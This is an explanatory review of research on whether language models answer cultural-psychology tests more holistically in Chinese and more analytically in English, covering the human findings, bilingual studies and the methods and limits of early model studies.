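# Do language models reason more holistically in Chinese and more analytically in English?

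## What are holistic and analytic thinking, and how are they tested?

Holistic and analytic thinking are two styles of reasoning that cultural psychologists use to compare East Asians with Westerners. In a common test, a person is given a seagull, the sky and a dog and asked which two go together. Choosing the seagull and the dog is analytic, because it groups them by category as animals. Choosing the seagull and the sky is holistic, because it groups them by relationship, since gulls fly in the sky. Both answers are sensible. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) summarises the human research as showing that Americans tend to choose the seagull and the dog, while East Asians tend to choose the seagull and the sky.

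Since 2023, researchers have given items like this one to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and since 2025 they have compared a model's answers in Chinese and English. Psychologists designed nearly all of these tests for people, so it helps to know what each one measured in people before looking at a model's answers.

### The two styles and the theory behind them

Nisbett, Peng and colleagues defined the two styles in *Culture and Systems of Thought* (2001), and later researchers still quote their definitions. Holistic thinkers attend to the whole field and to the relationships between an object and its surroundings, and they explain events by those relationships. They rely more on experience than on abstract logic, expect things to change, and can accept that two opposed claims both have some truth. Analytic thinkers detach an object from its context, categorize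 it by its attributes, and use rules about the category to explain what it does. They rely more on formal logic and try to eliminate contradictions. A person's cognitive style is where they fall between the two on a given set of tasks. Everyone can think in both ways, so the claim is only about which one comes more readily.

Nisbett, Peng, Choi and Norenzayan trace these habits of thought to social life. In their account, farming in ancient China required cooperation with neighbours within a large, hierarchical state, and people with many obligations to others had reason to pay close attention to their social surroundings. They came to view the physical world in the same way, looking for relations between things because outcomes seemed to depend on them. The Greeks lived more by herding, fishing and trade, in small cities with a tradition of public debate. They could focus on an object and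 their own purposes with it, and look for the rules that governed it, while debate gave them a use for logic and for catching an opponent in a contradiction. The theory proposes that social organisation shaped attention, which shaped beliefs about the world and about how to gain knowledge, and that attention and these beliefs shaped habits of thought. The four psychologists call their account of the origins speculative, and their evidence about the present comes mostly from students.

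Social orientation is distinct from cognitive style, though writers often conflate them. It concerns whether people see themselves as separate from others (independent) or bound up with them (interdependent). The two are plausibly linked. *Culture and Attention* (Masuda, Batdorj and Senzaki, 2020) describes the idea that people who must stay sensitive to others' feelings learn to attend to context in general. But *Culture and Business* (Masuda, Ito and colleagues, 2020) keeps the two constructs apart, citing research in which Latinos and African Americans, whom psychologists usually describe as interdependent, showed weaker holistic tendencies than European Americans. So if a model gives more group-minded answers in Chinese than in English, that alone is not evidence that it reasons differently in the two languages.

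### Tasks that set a problem

This part describes the human differences as researchers first reported them. They may not hold up, since a study announced by the University of the Philippines (2026) in *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* found no clear East–West pattern.

**Triad grouping.** Tests like the seagull item date back at least to 1972, when the psychologist L.-H. Chiu showed American and Chinese children sets of three pictures, such as a man, a woman and a child. The Chinese children tended to group the woman with the child, because the mother takes care of the baby, while the American children tended to group the man with the woman, because both are adults.

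Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004), in *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, turned this into a word test for students. The test mixed ten scored sets, such as monkey, panda and bananas, with ten filler sets. The score is the number of relational groupings minus the number of categorical ones, so a student who groups seven sets by relationship and three by category scores 4. European Americans at the University of Michigan averaged below zero, showing a clear preference for categories. Students in Beijing who took the test in Chinese averaged 3.24.

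The scoring slightly favoured relational answers. Of the thirty pairs that a student could pick across the ten sets, fourteen counted as relational and eleven as categorical, so someone choosing at random would score about 1 on the relational side. The European Americans still preferred categories. Ji and colleagues removed the imbalance in a follow-up study, where each set (carrot, rabbit and eggplant, for example) had exactly one pair of each kind. The balanced version is safer for testing a language model, because noise in the answers then pulls the score towards zero rather than towards relational answers.

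In attribution tasks, respondents explain why somebody did something. Explaining the behavior by the person's character counts as analytic, and explaining it by the circumstances counts as holistic. In the best-known early study, by Morris and Peng in 1994, Americans explained mass murders almost entirely by the murderers' mental instability and other bad traits, while Chinese explanations of the same events also included the situation and even the state of society. Morris and Peng also showed people cartoons of fish moving in relation to one another. Chinese participants more often attributed an individual fish's movement to outside forces, and Americans more often attributed it to internal ones.

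Versions for models replace the free explanation with ratings. In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) wrote thirty everyday scenarios, each with four statements to rate from 1 to 7. Hu and colleagues used one scenario, about an employee who keeps arriving late, with ten possible reasons, and added up the ratings into an individual index and a collective index. The two designs measure slightly different things. The collective index is based on a finding that East Asians, when they blame someone's character, are more likely than Americans to blame the character of a group, which is still different from blaming circumstances such as traffic.

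**Implausible syllogisms.** A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) gives an example from a test of language models: all things made of plants are healthy; cigarettes are made of plants; therefore cigarettes are healthy. The argument is valid, but its conclusion is absurd. Respondents who reject the argument are relying on experience rather than logic, so frequent rejection counts as a sign of holistic thinking.

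Norenzayan and colleagues (2002) gave Korean and American students valid and invalid arguments. Some had plausible conclusions, some had implausible ones, and some were abstract, with no content. Students in both countries found arguments with plausible conclusions more convincing than they should have. The Koreans were more inclined than the Americans to reject a valid argument because its conclusion was implausible. Both groups did equally well on the abstract arguments, and Nisbett and colleagues infer that the students were equally able to use logic but differed in what they did when it conflicted with their beliefs.

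Unlike the triads, this task has a right answer, because the students were told to judge validity. A strong model that handles simple logic reliably will accept the cigarette argument in any language, so the task is a poor way to detect a language effect.

**Predicting change.** In this task, introduced by Ji, Nisbett and Su in 2001, respondents read or hear about a present situation and estimate how likely it is to change. In one item, which Dolan reports from the research on models, two kindergarteners are fighting, and the respondent estimates the probability that they will become lovers as adults. The score is the average probability. Chinese participants expected more change than Americans did. Consistent with this result, *Development and Validation of the Holistic Cognition Scale* (Lux, Grover and Teo, 2021) describes holistic thinkers as expecting large, cyclical changes, in which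 a thing may turn into its opposite, and analytic thinkers as expecting gradual movement in the present direction. However, if every item is about an unlikely reversal, a respondent who keeps all estimates near the middle of the scale will also look holistic.

**Describing a scene.** In a 2001 study, Masuda and Nisbett showed Japanese and American participants animated underwater scenes and asked what they had seen. Americans usually began with the most prominent fish, while Japanese participants usually began with the setting, for instance by saying that there was a lake or pond. Both groups mentioned details of the main fish equally often, but the Japanese made about 70 percent more statements about the background and about twice as many about relations involving inanimate parts of the scene. In a later memory test, the Japanese were worse at recognising the fish when it appeared against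 a different background, but the Americans were not.

Hu and colleagues adapted this test for models that can process images. They asked for a detailed description and counted all the objects in it. This is a looser measure than the original, in which the difference was only in the background. A model that simply writes longer descriptions will tend to name more objects and so score as more holistic.

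**Contradiction.** Peng and Nisbett gave Chinese and American participants short summaries of social science findings that seemed to conflict. For example, one summary implied that older prisoners should stay in prison when prisons are overcrowded, and another implied that they should be released first. Some participants read one summary from a pair and others read both. Americans who read both rated the more plausible summary higher than did Americans who read it alone, as though the conflict had made them take sides. Chinese participants who read both rated them equally plausible. Nisbett and colleagues acknowledge that neither response is good reasoning about evidence.

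The nearest equivalent in research on models is to examine the text of their answers. The current debate about prompt language (the language in which the model is asked the question) began with *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI*, a 2025 paper by Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang. They treated "it depends" answers, and answers that gave a range instead of a single number, as signs of holistic thinking. But developers also train models to hedge, so a cautious answer may have nothing to do with tolerance of contradiction.

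### Scales that ask for agreement

The other family of tests consists of questionnaires, which psychologists call self-report scales. The respondent reads general statements and marks how far he or she agrees, often from 1 to 7. The standard one for cognitive style is the Analysis-Holism Scale. Its 24 statements fall into four parts:

- Attention: whether one looks first at the whole or at the separate parts.
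- Causality: whether events come from a web of connected circumstances or from the dispositions of individuals.
- Contradiction: whether one looks for a compromise between opposing claims or picks the more plausible one.
- Change: whether the world moves in cycles or in a steady line.

The higher the total, the more holistic the respondent.

Lux and colleagues, who built a rival 16-item scale, found that this one has low reliability, that some of its statements nearly repeat others, and that some combine two questions. They also found an uneven number of reverse-scored statements, where agreement counts as analytic. This matters for chatbots because developers train them to be agreeable. If most statements in a part are scored in the same direction, a respondent that tends to agree will get a high or low score whatever the content.

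Social orientation is measured with separate scales. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*, Lu, Song and Zhang gave models statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group", where agreement counts as interdependent. They also used a picture test, the Inclusion of Other in the Self Scale, in which the respondent picks a pair of circles to represent the relationship between a person and, say, that person's family or colleagues. The pairs range from fully separate to almost wholly overlapping, and more overlap counts as more interdependent. Aron, Aron and Smollan published the scale in 1992 to measure how close two people are, not to reproduce an East–West difference. Although the respondent chooses a picture, the test works like a questionnaire because the respondent is describing a relationship rather than solving a problem.

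Agreeing with a statement about context is different from using context to solve a problem. A person may sincerely believe that everything is connected and still pair the seagull with the dog. The gap could be wider in a language model, because its training text includes a great deal *about* Eastern and Western thought, and it can produce the matching opinions without grouping, explaining or predicting in the matching way. *The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models* (2023), an early test of ChatGPT, used a triad task alongside the Analysis-Holism Scale because of concerns about bias in self-reports and about how well an AI can answer questions about attitudes. Where a scale and a task disagree, the task is the better evidence about reasoning. The ratings in the attribution task fall between the two, because they measure agreement, but with an explanation of one particular case.

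### Making a model the test subject

To test a model, researchers give it the same text that a human participant would read and record its answer. An item is one question, vignette or puzzle. A run is one answer to an item, with nothing carried over from earlier answers. Dolan reports that Lu, Song and Zhang collected 100 runs in English and 100 in Chinese for each measure, and reset the system between runs. Hu and colleagues also used 100 runs for each combination of model and language, which they chose to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a modest difference.

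Repeated runs can differ because a model does not compute a single answer. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. If the model gives option *i* a raw score z_i, then at temperature T the probability of that option is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

At a temperature of 1, the software picks each option with the probability the model assigns to it. As the temperature approaches 0, the chance of picking the most probable option approaches 100%. Hu and colleagues used a temperature of 1, and Sun and Wang used 0.

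The choice of temperature affects what a study can detect. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of pairing the seagull with the dog when prompted in English and a 60 percent chance in Chinese. At temperature 1, a hundred runs in each language will show the gap. At temperature 0, the model picks the dog every time in both languages, so the study finds no difference. Now suppose the chances are 55 percent and 45 percent. At temperature 1, the difference is small and easy to miss, but at temperature 0 the model always picks the dog in English and never in Chinese. Two studies of the same model could therefore report conflicting results for the same item only because they used different temperatures.

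More runs also cannot make up for having few items. A hundred runs on four syllogisms give a precise estimate of how the model answers those four, but little information about how it would answer a fifth. Sun and Wang make this objection to Lu, Song and Zhang, whose tasks had 4 to 12 items each. Sun and Wang's own experiments had 30 to 60, apart from a small picture test. They add that many items from the published human studies are probably in the models' training data, so a model might be recalling a known item and its usual answer. Using new items, rather than more runs, helps with this problem.

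Most of the studies report their results as an effect size, usually Cohen's d:

d = (average in one language − average in the other) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around their average. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Those labels come from research on people, where the spread reflects differences between individuals. When all the answers come from one model, the spread reflects only how much that model varies from run to run or from item to item, which can be very little. For example, in a comparison of wording rather than language, Sun and Wang added a line saying roughly that people grow and change, and the models' estimates of improvement rose by 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1. The d was about 2.1, very large by human standards, because the standard deviation was only about 0.08. A large d from a model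 therefore shows a consistent difference but not necessarily a big one, so the raw averages are worth reading beside it. A hundred runs of a model are also not equivalent to a sample of a hundred people. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about their own statistics, which they use to describe shifts in a model's output and not to estimate anything about a human population.

These tests measure a pattern in answers. Sun and Wang object that a collectivism scale assumes the respondent has a concept of itself, and that a language model has no self to measure. Zhang and Lu, on the other side of that dispute, told Dolan that they do not think AI possesses culture as people do, and that the tendencies they found probably reflect patterns in the training text. *RLHF shapes how LLMs see themselves*, which gave five models a 40-item questionnaire on thinking styles, says that strictly speaking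 they have no cognitive style and treats the scores as self-description. So a "more holistic reasoning style in Chinese" means that a model's Chinese answers to these items fall closer to the ones psychologists score as holistic than its English answers do. Different processes inside the model could produce the same answers.

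## How solid are the human findings, and does language alone shift people?

Calling a model's answers holistic or analytic assumes that East Asians and Westerners differ on these tests. Most early studies were small and used students. Later studies, many of them larger, confirmed some of the differences, cast doubt on others and found at least one in the opposite direction.

### Replications with large samples

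A 2002 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Daphna Oyserman pooled the results of earlier studies and found large effects of individualism and collectivism on attribution and cognitive style. But journals tend to publish striking results, and a meta-analysis of published studies inherits that bias. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) gives an idea of how much this can matter. It repeated 28 published psychology experiments with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. The median effect size was 0.60 in the originals and 0.15 in the repeats.

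One of the 28 was a test of formal versus intuitive reasoning that Norenzayan and colleagues published in 2002. Participants saw a target, such as a drawing of a flower, and two groups of four flowers. In one group, every flower shared a single feature with the target, such as stem length. In the other, the flowers resembled the target overall but had no single feature in common. Matching by the single feature counts as following a rule, which is the analytic choice. When asked which group the target *belonged to*, European Americans and East Asians both followed the rule about 70 percent of the time. When asked which group it was more *similar to*, European Americans still followed the rule 69 percent of the time, but East Asians only 41 percent. That contrast was between 18 European Americans and 18 East Asians.

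Klein and colleagues gave the task to 7,396 people, who chose rule-based answers 64 percent of the time when the question said "belongs to" and 44 percent when it said "similar to" (d = 0.86), so the wording matters a good deal. Only ten of the project's 125 samples came from mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan or Japan, so a mostly non-East-Asian group answered much as the East Asians had in 2002. The original European Americans were the exception, because they ignored the wording. Klein and colleagues had planned to compare the two wordings, not the cultures, but in an exploratory analysis the wording effect was one of only three whose size differed significantly between more and less Western samples. Critics add that the project mostly sampled Westernised people, even outside the West, which would hide cultural differences. I think the cultural difference on this task is uncertain rather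 than refuted.

The project also covered attribution. In the original experiment, by Miyamoto and Kitayama, students read an essay on the death penalty, then learned that its writer had no choice about which side to argue. American students still inferred that the writer believed the essay (d = 2.47), while Japanese students made that inference much less strongly (d = 0.74). Klein and colleagues tested 7,197 people and found an effect of 1.82, which did not differ significantly between more and less Western samples. Miyamoto and Kitayama disagree with the implication. In the title of their reply, listed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Registered Replication Report*, they describe the cultural differences as "systematic and multifaceted".

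### Looking at scenes and shapes

Researchers have also studied visual attention in groups other than Americans and Japanese. In *Cultural variations in global and local attention and eye-movement patterns*, Čeněk, Tsai and Šašinka (2020) tracked the eyes of 58 Czech and 58 Taiwanese students as they viewed photographs for four seconds each. In photographs with one prominent object, the Czechs' gaze stopped on the object 8.2 times on average and the Taiwanese students' 6.8 times (effect size 1.15). The Taiwanese spent longer looking at the background, 1,218 milliseconds against 966 (effect size 0.90).

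Both differences fit the theory, and both are large. But the Taiwanese also had more recorded looking time in total, and they looked at the object for about as long as the Czechs did. The Taiwanese spent about 38 percent of their looking time on the background and the Czechs about 33 percent, a less striking gap. The two laboratories also used different eye-trackers, although Čeněk and colleagues matched the settings. Contrary to one prediction, the Taiwanese did not look back and forth between object and background more often than the Czechs did.

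The same students took a test with large digits made up of small digits. People who identify the large digit faster than the small ones have a "global" preference, which the theory associates with holistic thinking. Both groups had this preference, and the difference between them was small and not significant (0.29). In *Cultural Variations in Global Versus Local Processing*, Oishi, Jaswal and colleagues found that Japanese students were less globally oriented than Americans, the reverse of the predicted pattern. The result held up in a nationally representative sample of 1,843 Japanese and American adults.

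*Investigating the Geography of Thought Across Eleven Countries* (Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues, 2025), the broadest recent test, supports the same conclusion. It gave 993 students three perceptual tasks and found that countries differed, but not in the way the theory predicts. Taiwan was the only East Asian country included, so the study is a stronger test of the general theory than of the contrast between China and the United States. It also left out word grouping, attribution and syllogisms, the tasks that matter most for a model that works with text.

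"Western" is a loose label too. Masuda and colleagues cite research in which British and German participants fell between Americans and Japanese in their attention to context. An American average is therefore a questionable benchmark for English speakers, and even more so for everything written in English.

### Do the tasks agree within one person?

In 2010 the psychologist Jinkyung Na and colleagues tested whether holistic thinking is a personal trait. If it were, someone who groups the seagull with the sky should also tend to explain behaviour by circumstances and expect more change. They used ten measures of cognitive style and ten of social orientation. The measures distinguished between groups as expected, but within groups they barely correlated with one another. The researchers concluded that a construct can distinguish groups without being a valid measure of differences between individuals.

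This sounds contradictory, but a little arithmetic shows how it can happen. Suppose two countries differ by d = 0.3 on each of *k* tasks, and that within each country a person's score on one task does not predict their score on another. If researchers average the tasks, the difference between the countries becomes

d_average = 0.3 × √k,

because the unrelated individual variation partly cancels while the national difference remains. With ten tasks, that gives about 0.95, a large difference. Yet neither country need contain a recognisable type of person who is holistic across the board.

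Poor measurement could explain part of the result. *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests* (Lacko, Prošek and colleagues, 2023) reports that the internal consistency of Na's tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Random noise weakens correlations, so if two tasks each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 between them will show up as 0.2. But the paper also reviews other studies that found weak or no links between tasks, and between tasks and questionnaires. Its own study of six instruments, with 392 Czech participants, did not support the original theory's two dimensions either. In the Czech and Taiwanese comparison, performance on the digit test also did not predict where people looked in the photographs.

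Each person may still have a consistent mix of holistic and analytic habits. *Culture and personality revisited*, a study of Americans and Japanese by Na, Grossmann and colleagues, describes cognitive style as a set of loosely related attributes that form a stable personal profile. One person might reliably group things by relationship but explain behaviour by character. *Dimensions of holistic thinking* supports a similar view with experiments on Indian, Hong Kong Chinese, North American and British participants. Prompting people to use one kind of holistic thinking changed their performance only on tasks that required that kind.

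So grouping words relationally in Chinese shows a model's tendency on one task but does not establish a holistic "style", and researchers need to test the other tasks separately. They also cannot measure coherence across tasks by correlating runs, because runs of the same model are not separate individuals. The closer equivalent of Na's test is to check whether the models that shift most on one task also shift most on another.

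### Bilinguals tested in each language

Studies that compare Chinese people tested in Chinese with Americans tested in English cannot separate the effect of culture from that of language. To separate them, Ji and colleagues randomly assigned Chinese students in Beijing and at the University of Michigan to take their word-grouping test in Chinese or English. In the table, higher scores mean more relational grouping, and the effect sizes are calculated from the published test statistics.

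| Chinese students | Number | Tested in Chinese | Tested in English | Language effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland, in Beijing | 119 | 3.24 | 1.63 | d ≈ 0.4 |
| Mainland, in Michigan | 25 | 4.64 | −0.50 | d ≈ 1.4 |
| Hong Kong, in Michigan | 65 | 1.31 | 0.50 | not significant |
| Singapore, in Michigan | 21 | 1.38 | −0.38 | not significant |

Culture mattered even with language held constant. When everyone took the test in English in Michigan, the Chinese groups were still more relational than the European Americans (d of about 0.6 to 0.7). Language also mattered for the mainland students, and more so for those living in the United States, though the estimate for that group is imprecise because it comes from only 25 people. Ji and colleagues suggest that American surroundings gave these students a further cue for Western reasoning, which made them more sensitive to the language of the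 test.

The absence of an effect among the Singaporeans is weak evidence by itself, because there were only 21 of them and their scores differed by 1.76 points between languages, slightly more than in Beijing. Ji and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, which tested 57 students in Beijing and 59 in Hong Kong in both languages, about two weeks apart, using balanced word sets. The Beijing students were clearly more relational in Chinese, while the Hong Kong students were equally relational in both languages. The difference between the two cities was significant.

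This pattern counts against the idea that Chinese grammar or vocabulary itself makes people think relationally, since the Hong Kong students read Chinese too. English proficiency does not explain it well either. Among the students in Michigan who reported scores on a standard English test, scores barely correlated with grouping (r = 0.04), and the mainland and Taiwanese students averaged about the same as those from Hong Kong and Singapore. Ji and colleagues suggest the difference comes from how people learned English. Children in Hong Kong typically started at around three and used both languages in daily life, so the two languages may draw on one shared set of associations. Mainland students learned English later, mostly in class, and may have kept the associations more separate.

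Psychologists call this kind of shift *frame switching*. It happens when a person has absorbed more than one cultural outlook and a cue such as language activates one of them. In *Connecting and Separating Mind-Sets*, Oyserman, Sorensen and colleagues argue more broadly that cultural differences in perception result from whether the situation cues a collective or an individual mindset. They report eight studies in which people performed better when the mindset suited the task. On this view, most people can think both holistically and analytically, and culture affects which they do by default.

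Language can also change how bilinguals describe themselves. In *Language and the Bilingual Self* (2002), Michael Ross, Elaine Xun and Anne Wilson randomly assigned Chinese-born students in Canada to answer in Chinese or English. Those who wrote in Chinese described themselves more often as members of groups, agreed more with Chinese cultural views and reported lower self-esteem. They made about as many unfavourable statements about themselves as favourable ones, while those who wrote in English, like Canadian-born students, made more favourable statements than unfavourable ones. These findings are evidence about social orientation and self-presentation, not cognitive style.

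Ji and colleagues showed that English can move Chinese speakers towards the American pattern. They could not test whether Chinese moves English speakers towards the Chinese pattern, because they could not find enough Americans who were literate in Chinese.

### The foreign-language effect on moral choices

Moral dilemmas produce a different kind of language effect. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man into the trolley's path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but not pushing the man. In *Many Labs 2*, 71 percent of participants judged a version of the first act permissible, and 17 percent a version of the second.

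Albert Costa and colleagues, in *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), gave both dilemmas to native speakers of Spanish and English, either in their own language or in the other, which they had learned as a foreign language. In the footbridge dilemma, 18 percent of those reading in their native language chose to push the man, compared with 44 percent of those reading in the foreign one. In the switch dilemma, about 80 percent chose to divert the trolley in either language. Later meta-analyses, including one by Circi and colleagues in 2021, support an effect on dilemmas like the footbridge, but the average effect is small and well below that 26-point gap.

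There are several competing explanations:

- **Less emotion.** People learn a foreign language in less emotional settings, so the thought of pushing a man to his death may feel less vivid.
- **More deliberation.** Reading in a foreign language takes effort and may encourage people to weigh the numbers more carefully.
- **Weaker norms.** People learn rules such as "do not kill" in their native language, and a foreign language may bring them to mind less strongly.
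- **Misunderstanding.** Some people may not follow the story and may answer more or less at random.

Random answers alone cannot explain Costa's result. About four in five readers would have to be guessing to raise the share who push from 18 to 44 percent, and that much guessing would lower the share who divert the trolley from 81 to about 56 percent. The share who divert it stayed at about 80 percent. Later experiments count against the idea that people simply deliberate more in a foreign language. Hayakawa and colleagues (2017) measured concern for outcomes and concern for rules separately, and found that a foreign language reduced concern for rules without increasing concern for outcomes. Białek and colleagues (2019) found less sensitivity to both. Emotion and norms remain plausible explanations, but they are hard to tell apart because breaking a strong norm is usually upsetting.

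A Chinese student tested in English may experience both the foreign-language effect, which depends on the language being foreign to the student, and frame switching, which depends on the culture associated with the language. Ji's experiments cannot fully separate the two because the bilinguals were native Chinese speakers, but the results were not linked to English proficiency, which favours frame switching.

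### What would a human-like shift look like in a model?

On word grouping, a model that resembled the mainland bilinguals would choose more relational pairs in Chinese than in English. The raw size of the human shift is a better guide here than d. Choosing a relationship instead of a category on one triad adds two points to Ji's score, so the gap between languages was about 0.8 of a triad in ten in Beijing and about 2.6 in Michigan. A human-like shift would therefore be roughly 8 to 26 percentage points. If a model switched from nearly always choosing categories to nearly always choosing relationships, its shift would be far larger than any in these experiments.

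A model that showed no shift between languages would also resemble bilingual people, since the Hong Kong students showed none, but a model that reliably shifted towards categories in Chinese would not.

The human evidence suggests that a model's shifts would be uneven across tasks. In Chinese, a model might group objects more by their relationships but hardly change how it explains people's behaviour, or it might describe itself as more group-minded but solve problems the same way. If it shifted equally strongly on every task and questionnaire, it would look more like it was imitating the textbook contrast between East and West than behaving like a bilingual person.

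For moral dilemmas, the direction of the effect would depend on which language is foreign to the model, and it is not obvious that either is for a model trained on large amounts of both. If one is, the model should be more willing to push the man when asked in that language, but about equally willing to divert the trolley in both.

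## What did the first studies of Chinese and English prompts find?

The earliest test of a chatbot's cognitive style compared the chatbot with people and did not compare languages. Two years later, in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) asked two models the same questions in Chinese and in English. The answers differed in the direction that cultural psychology predicts.

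### ChatGPT against human norms

*The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, on four published measures, with ten runs in each condition. On the Analysis-Holism Scale, GPT-3.5 averaged 5.35 out of 7 and GPT-4 averaged 5.01, compared with a human norm of 4.87. Both differences were statistically significant. The standard deviation among the 702 people behind the norm was 0.49, so GPT-3.5 scored about one standard deviation above them and GPT-4 only about 0.3. GPT-4's small difference was significant partly because its ten runs hardly varied.

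On a triad test with ten scored sets, GPT-3.5 grouped items by relationship 87 percent of the time and GPT-4 did so 85 percent of the time. Both rates were higher than the average person's in most of the Chinese provinces with comparable data. On social orientation, GPT-3.5 averaged 6.98 out of 7 for statements about being independent and 5.85 for statements about being interdependent, compared with human norms of 4.73 and 4.81. People can hold both views to some degree, but a model that agrees so strongly with both probably tends to agree with statements regardless of their content.

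The researchers wrote that their findings held when they altered the "prompting language", but their methods section describes paraphrased prompts and mentions no Chinese version. The study still gives a starting point for the language question. If GPT-4 already groups by relationship 85 percent of the time, a Chinese prompt can raise that by at most 15 percentage points, which is less than the shift among mainland students in Michigan.

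### How Lu, Song and Zhang compared the languages

The two models were gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023, and ERNIE-3.5-8K-0205, from the Chinese company Baidu. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers chose Chinese and English because the languages embody different cultural values and both have enough speakers to supply plenty of training text. They predicted that the models' answers would be more interdependent and more holistic in Chinese than in English.

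They used seven measures, four of social orientation and three of cognitive style. The table combines the three similar questionnaires on collectivism. The numbers of questionnaire statements, vignettes, arguments and forecasts come from Sun and Wang.

| Measure | What the model did | Items | Answers in Chinese, compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three collectivism questionnaires | Rated statements about individuals and groups | 21 in all | More interdependent |
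| Overlapping circles | Chose a diagram for a person's ties to family, friends, relatives or colleagues | 4 relationships | More overlap |
| Attribution | Rated personality and circumstances as causes of behaviour | 12 | More weight on circumstances |
| Syllogisms | Judged valid arguments with implausible conclusions | 4 | More rejections |
| Expected change | Estimated how likely a situation was to change | 4 | Higher probabilities |

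All seven measures moved in the predicted direction in both GPT and ERNIE. If language made no difference and each measure were equally likely to move either way, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 128 for each model. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the three questionnaires measure much the same thing. Counting them as one measure raises the chance to 1 in 32 for each model, and it would still be surprising for both models to show this pattern by chance.

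Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards", which means a d of about 0.5 to 0.8 or more. Any d from a model depends on how much its runs vary. GPT-4's runs on the Analysis-Holism Scale had a standard deviation of 0.10. With so little variation, a large effect of 0.8 would be a difference of 0.08 points on a seven-point scale, which no user would notice. With human-like variation of 0.5, it would be 0.4 points.

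Sun and Wang list the temperature of the original runs as 0, a setting at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time. The standard deviation would then be close to zero, and almost any consistent difference between the languages would produce a d far above 0.8. The effects were only medium to large, which suggests that the answers varied more than this, whatever the temperature was.

### Social orientation

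The questionnaires measured agreement with statements such as "Individuals should stick with the group even through difficulties." A model that agreed more readily in Chinese, whatever the statement, would appear more interdependent on items like this. GPT-3.5's scores show that this is a real concern.

The circles help test whether a habit of agreeing explains the results, because such a habit does not favour any of the diagrams. Both models chose pairs of circles with more overlap in Chinese, which suggests that agreeableness is not the whole explanation. They may have described relationships as closer in Chinese, or reproduced a convention in Chinese writing about families and colleagues. Either would be a difference in social orientation as these tests define it.

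### Attribution and expected change

The evidence on reasoning comes from the other three tasks. In the attribution task, the models read short stories about people's behaviour and rated personality and circumstances as causes. They gave more weight to circumstances in Chinese and more to personality in English.

This is probably the best of the three tasks. It had the most items and, according to Sun and Wang, was the only one of the seven measures to use unpublished material, so the stories and the usual answers are less likely to have been in the models' training data. But the result concerns only the difference between the languages. A model's answers could give the situation more weight in Chinese than in English and still blame the person most of the time in both.

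The result for expected change is harder to interpret. The models gave higher probabilities in Chinese to unlikely changes, such as the fighting kindergarteners becoming lovers, but this may only mean that their Chinese estimates were closer to the middle of the scale. Testing some likely changes as well would separate the two explanations. For example, two toddlers who are inseparable today will probably have drifted apart by the age of forty. If the models predict more change in Chinese, they should give this a higher probability in Chinese than in English, but if their Chinese estimates are only closer to the middle, they should give it a lower one.

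### The argument that cigarettes are healthy

If all things made of plants are healthy, and cigarettes are made of plants, then cigarettes are healthy. This argument has the form "all A are B; all C are A; therefore all C are B", which is valid whatever A, B and C stand for. A model that rejects the argument when asked whether it is valid has therefore made a logical mistake.

Psychologists nevertheless count the rejection as holistic because they theorize that the respondent can follow the logic but gives more weight to experience. In *Cultural Preferences for Formal versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Norenzayan, Nisbett and colleagues found some support for that theory in people, because their cultural groups differed only when logic and intuition conflicted.

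Lu and colleagues found that the models rejected such arguments more often in Chinese. That could have happened for several reasons, which predict different answers to other kinds of argument:

| Why the model rejects the cigarette argument | Valid argument, plausible conclusion | Invalid argument, plausible conclusion | Valid argument, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives more weight to experience than to form | Accepts | Often accepts | Accepts |
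| It is worse at logic in Chinese | Sometimes rejects | Sometimes accepts | Sometimes rejects |
| It is reluctant to call any argument valid | Rejects more often | Rejects more often | Rejects more often |
| It thinks the question is whether the conclusion is true | Accepts | Accepts | Has nothing to go on |

Only the first of these is what psychologists mean by a holistic style. All four would lead the model to reject a valid argument with an implausible conclusion, the kind Dolan describes in the study, so the result is consistent with a holistic style but doesn't distinguish it from the other three. A general reluctance to call arguments valid could affect people's answers too. Korean students have been less willing than European Americans to call arguments valid, but no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

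Translation could cause the misunderstanding in the last row. The everyday Chinese word *héli* means "reasonable", and people use it for both sound reasoning and sensible claims. If a Chinese prompt asked whether the argument was *héli*, "no" would be a good answer. A prompt that asked whether the conclusion follows from the premises, even if the premises are false, would be much less ambiguous.

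Chatbots may also reject this example for a reason that does not apply to students. Developers train them not to give dangerous health advice, so a model may avoid endorsing any sentence that ends in "cigarettes are healthy". If that training works better in one language than in the other, the rejection rates will differ for reasons unrelated to cognitive style. A valid argument with a harmless false conclusion, such as that penguins can fly, would be a better test.

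### Answers that depend on the situation

Lu and colleagues also looked at how the models worded their answers. They counted "it depends" answers and ranges of scores as holistic, and both were more common in Chinese. For example, someone asked to rate how far a behaviour reflects personality might answer "4 to 6, depending on how well he knew the others" instead of "5".

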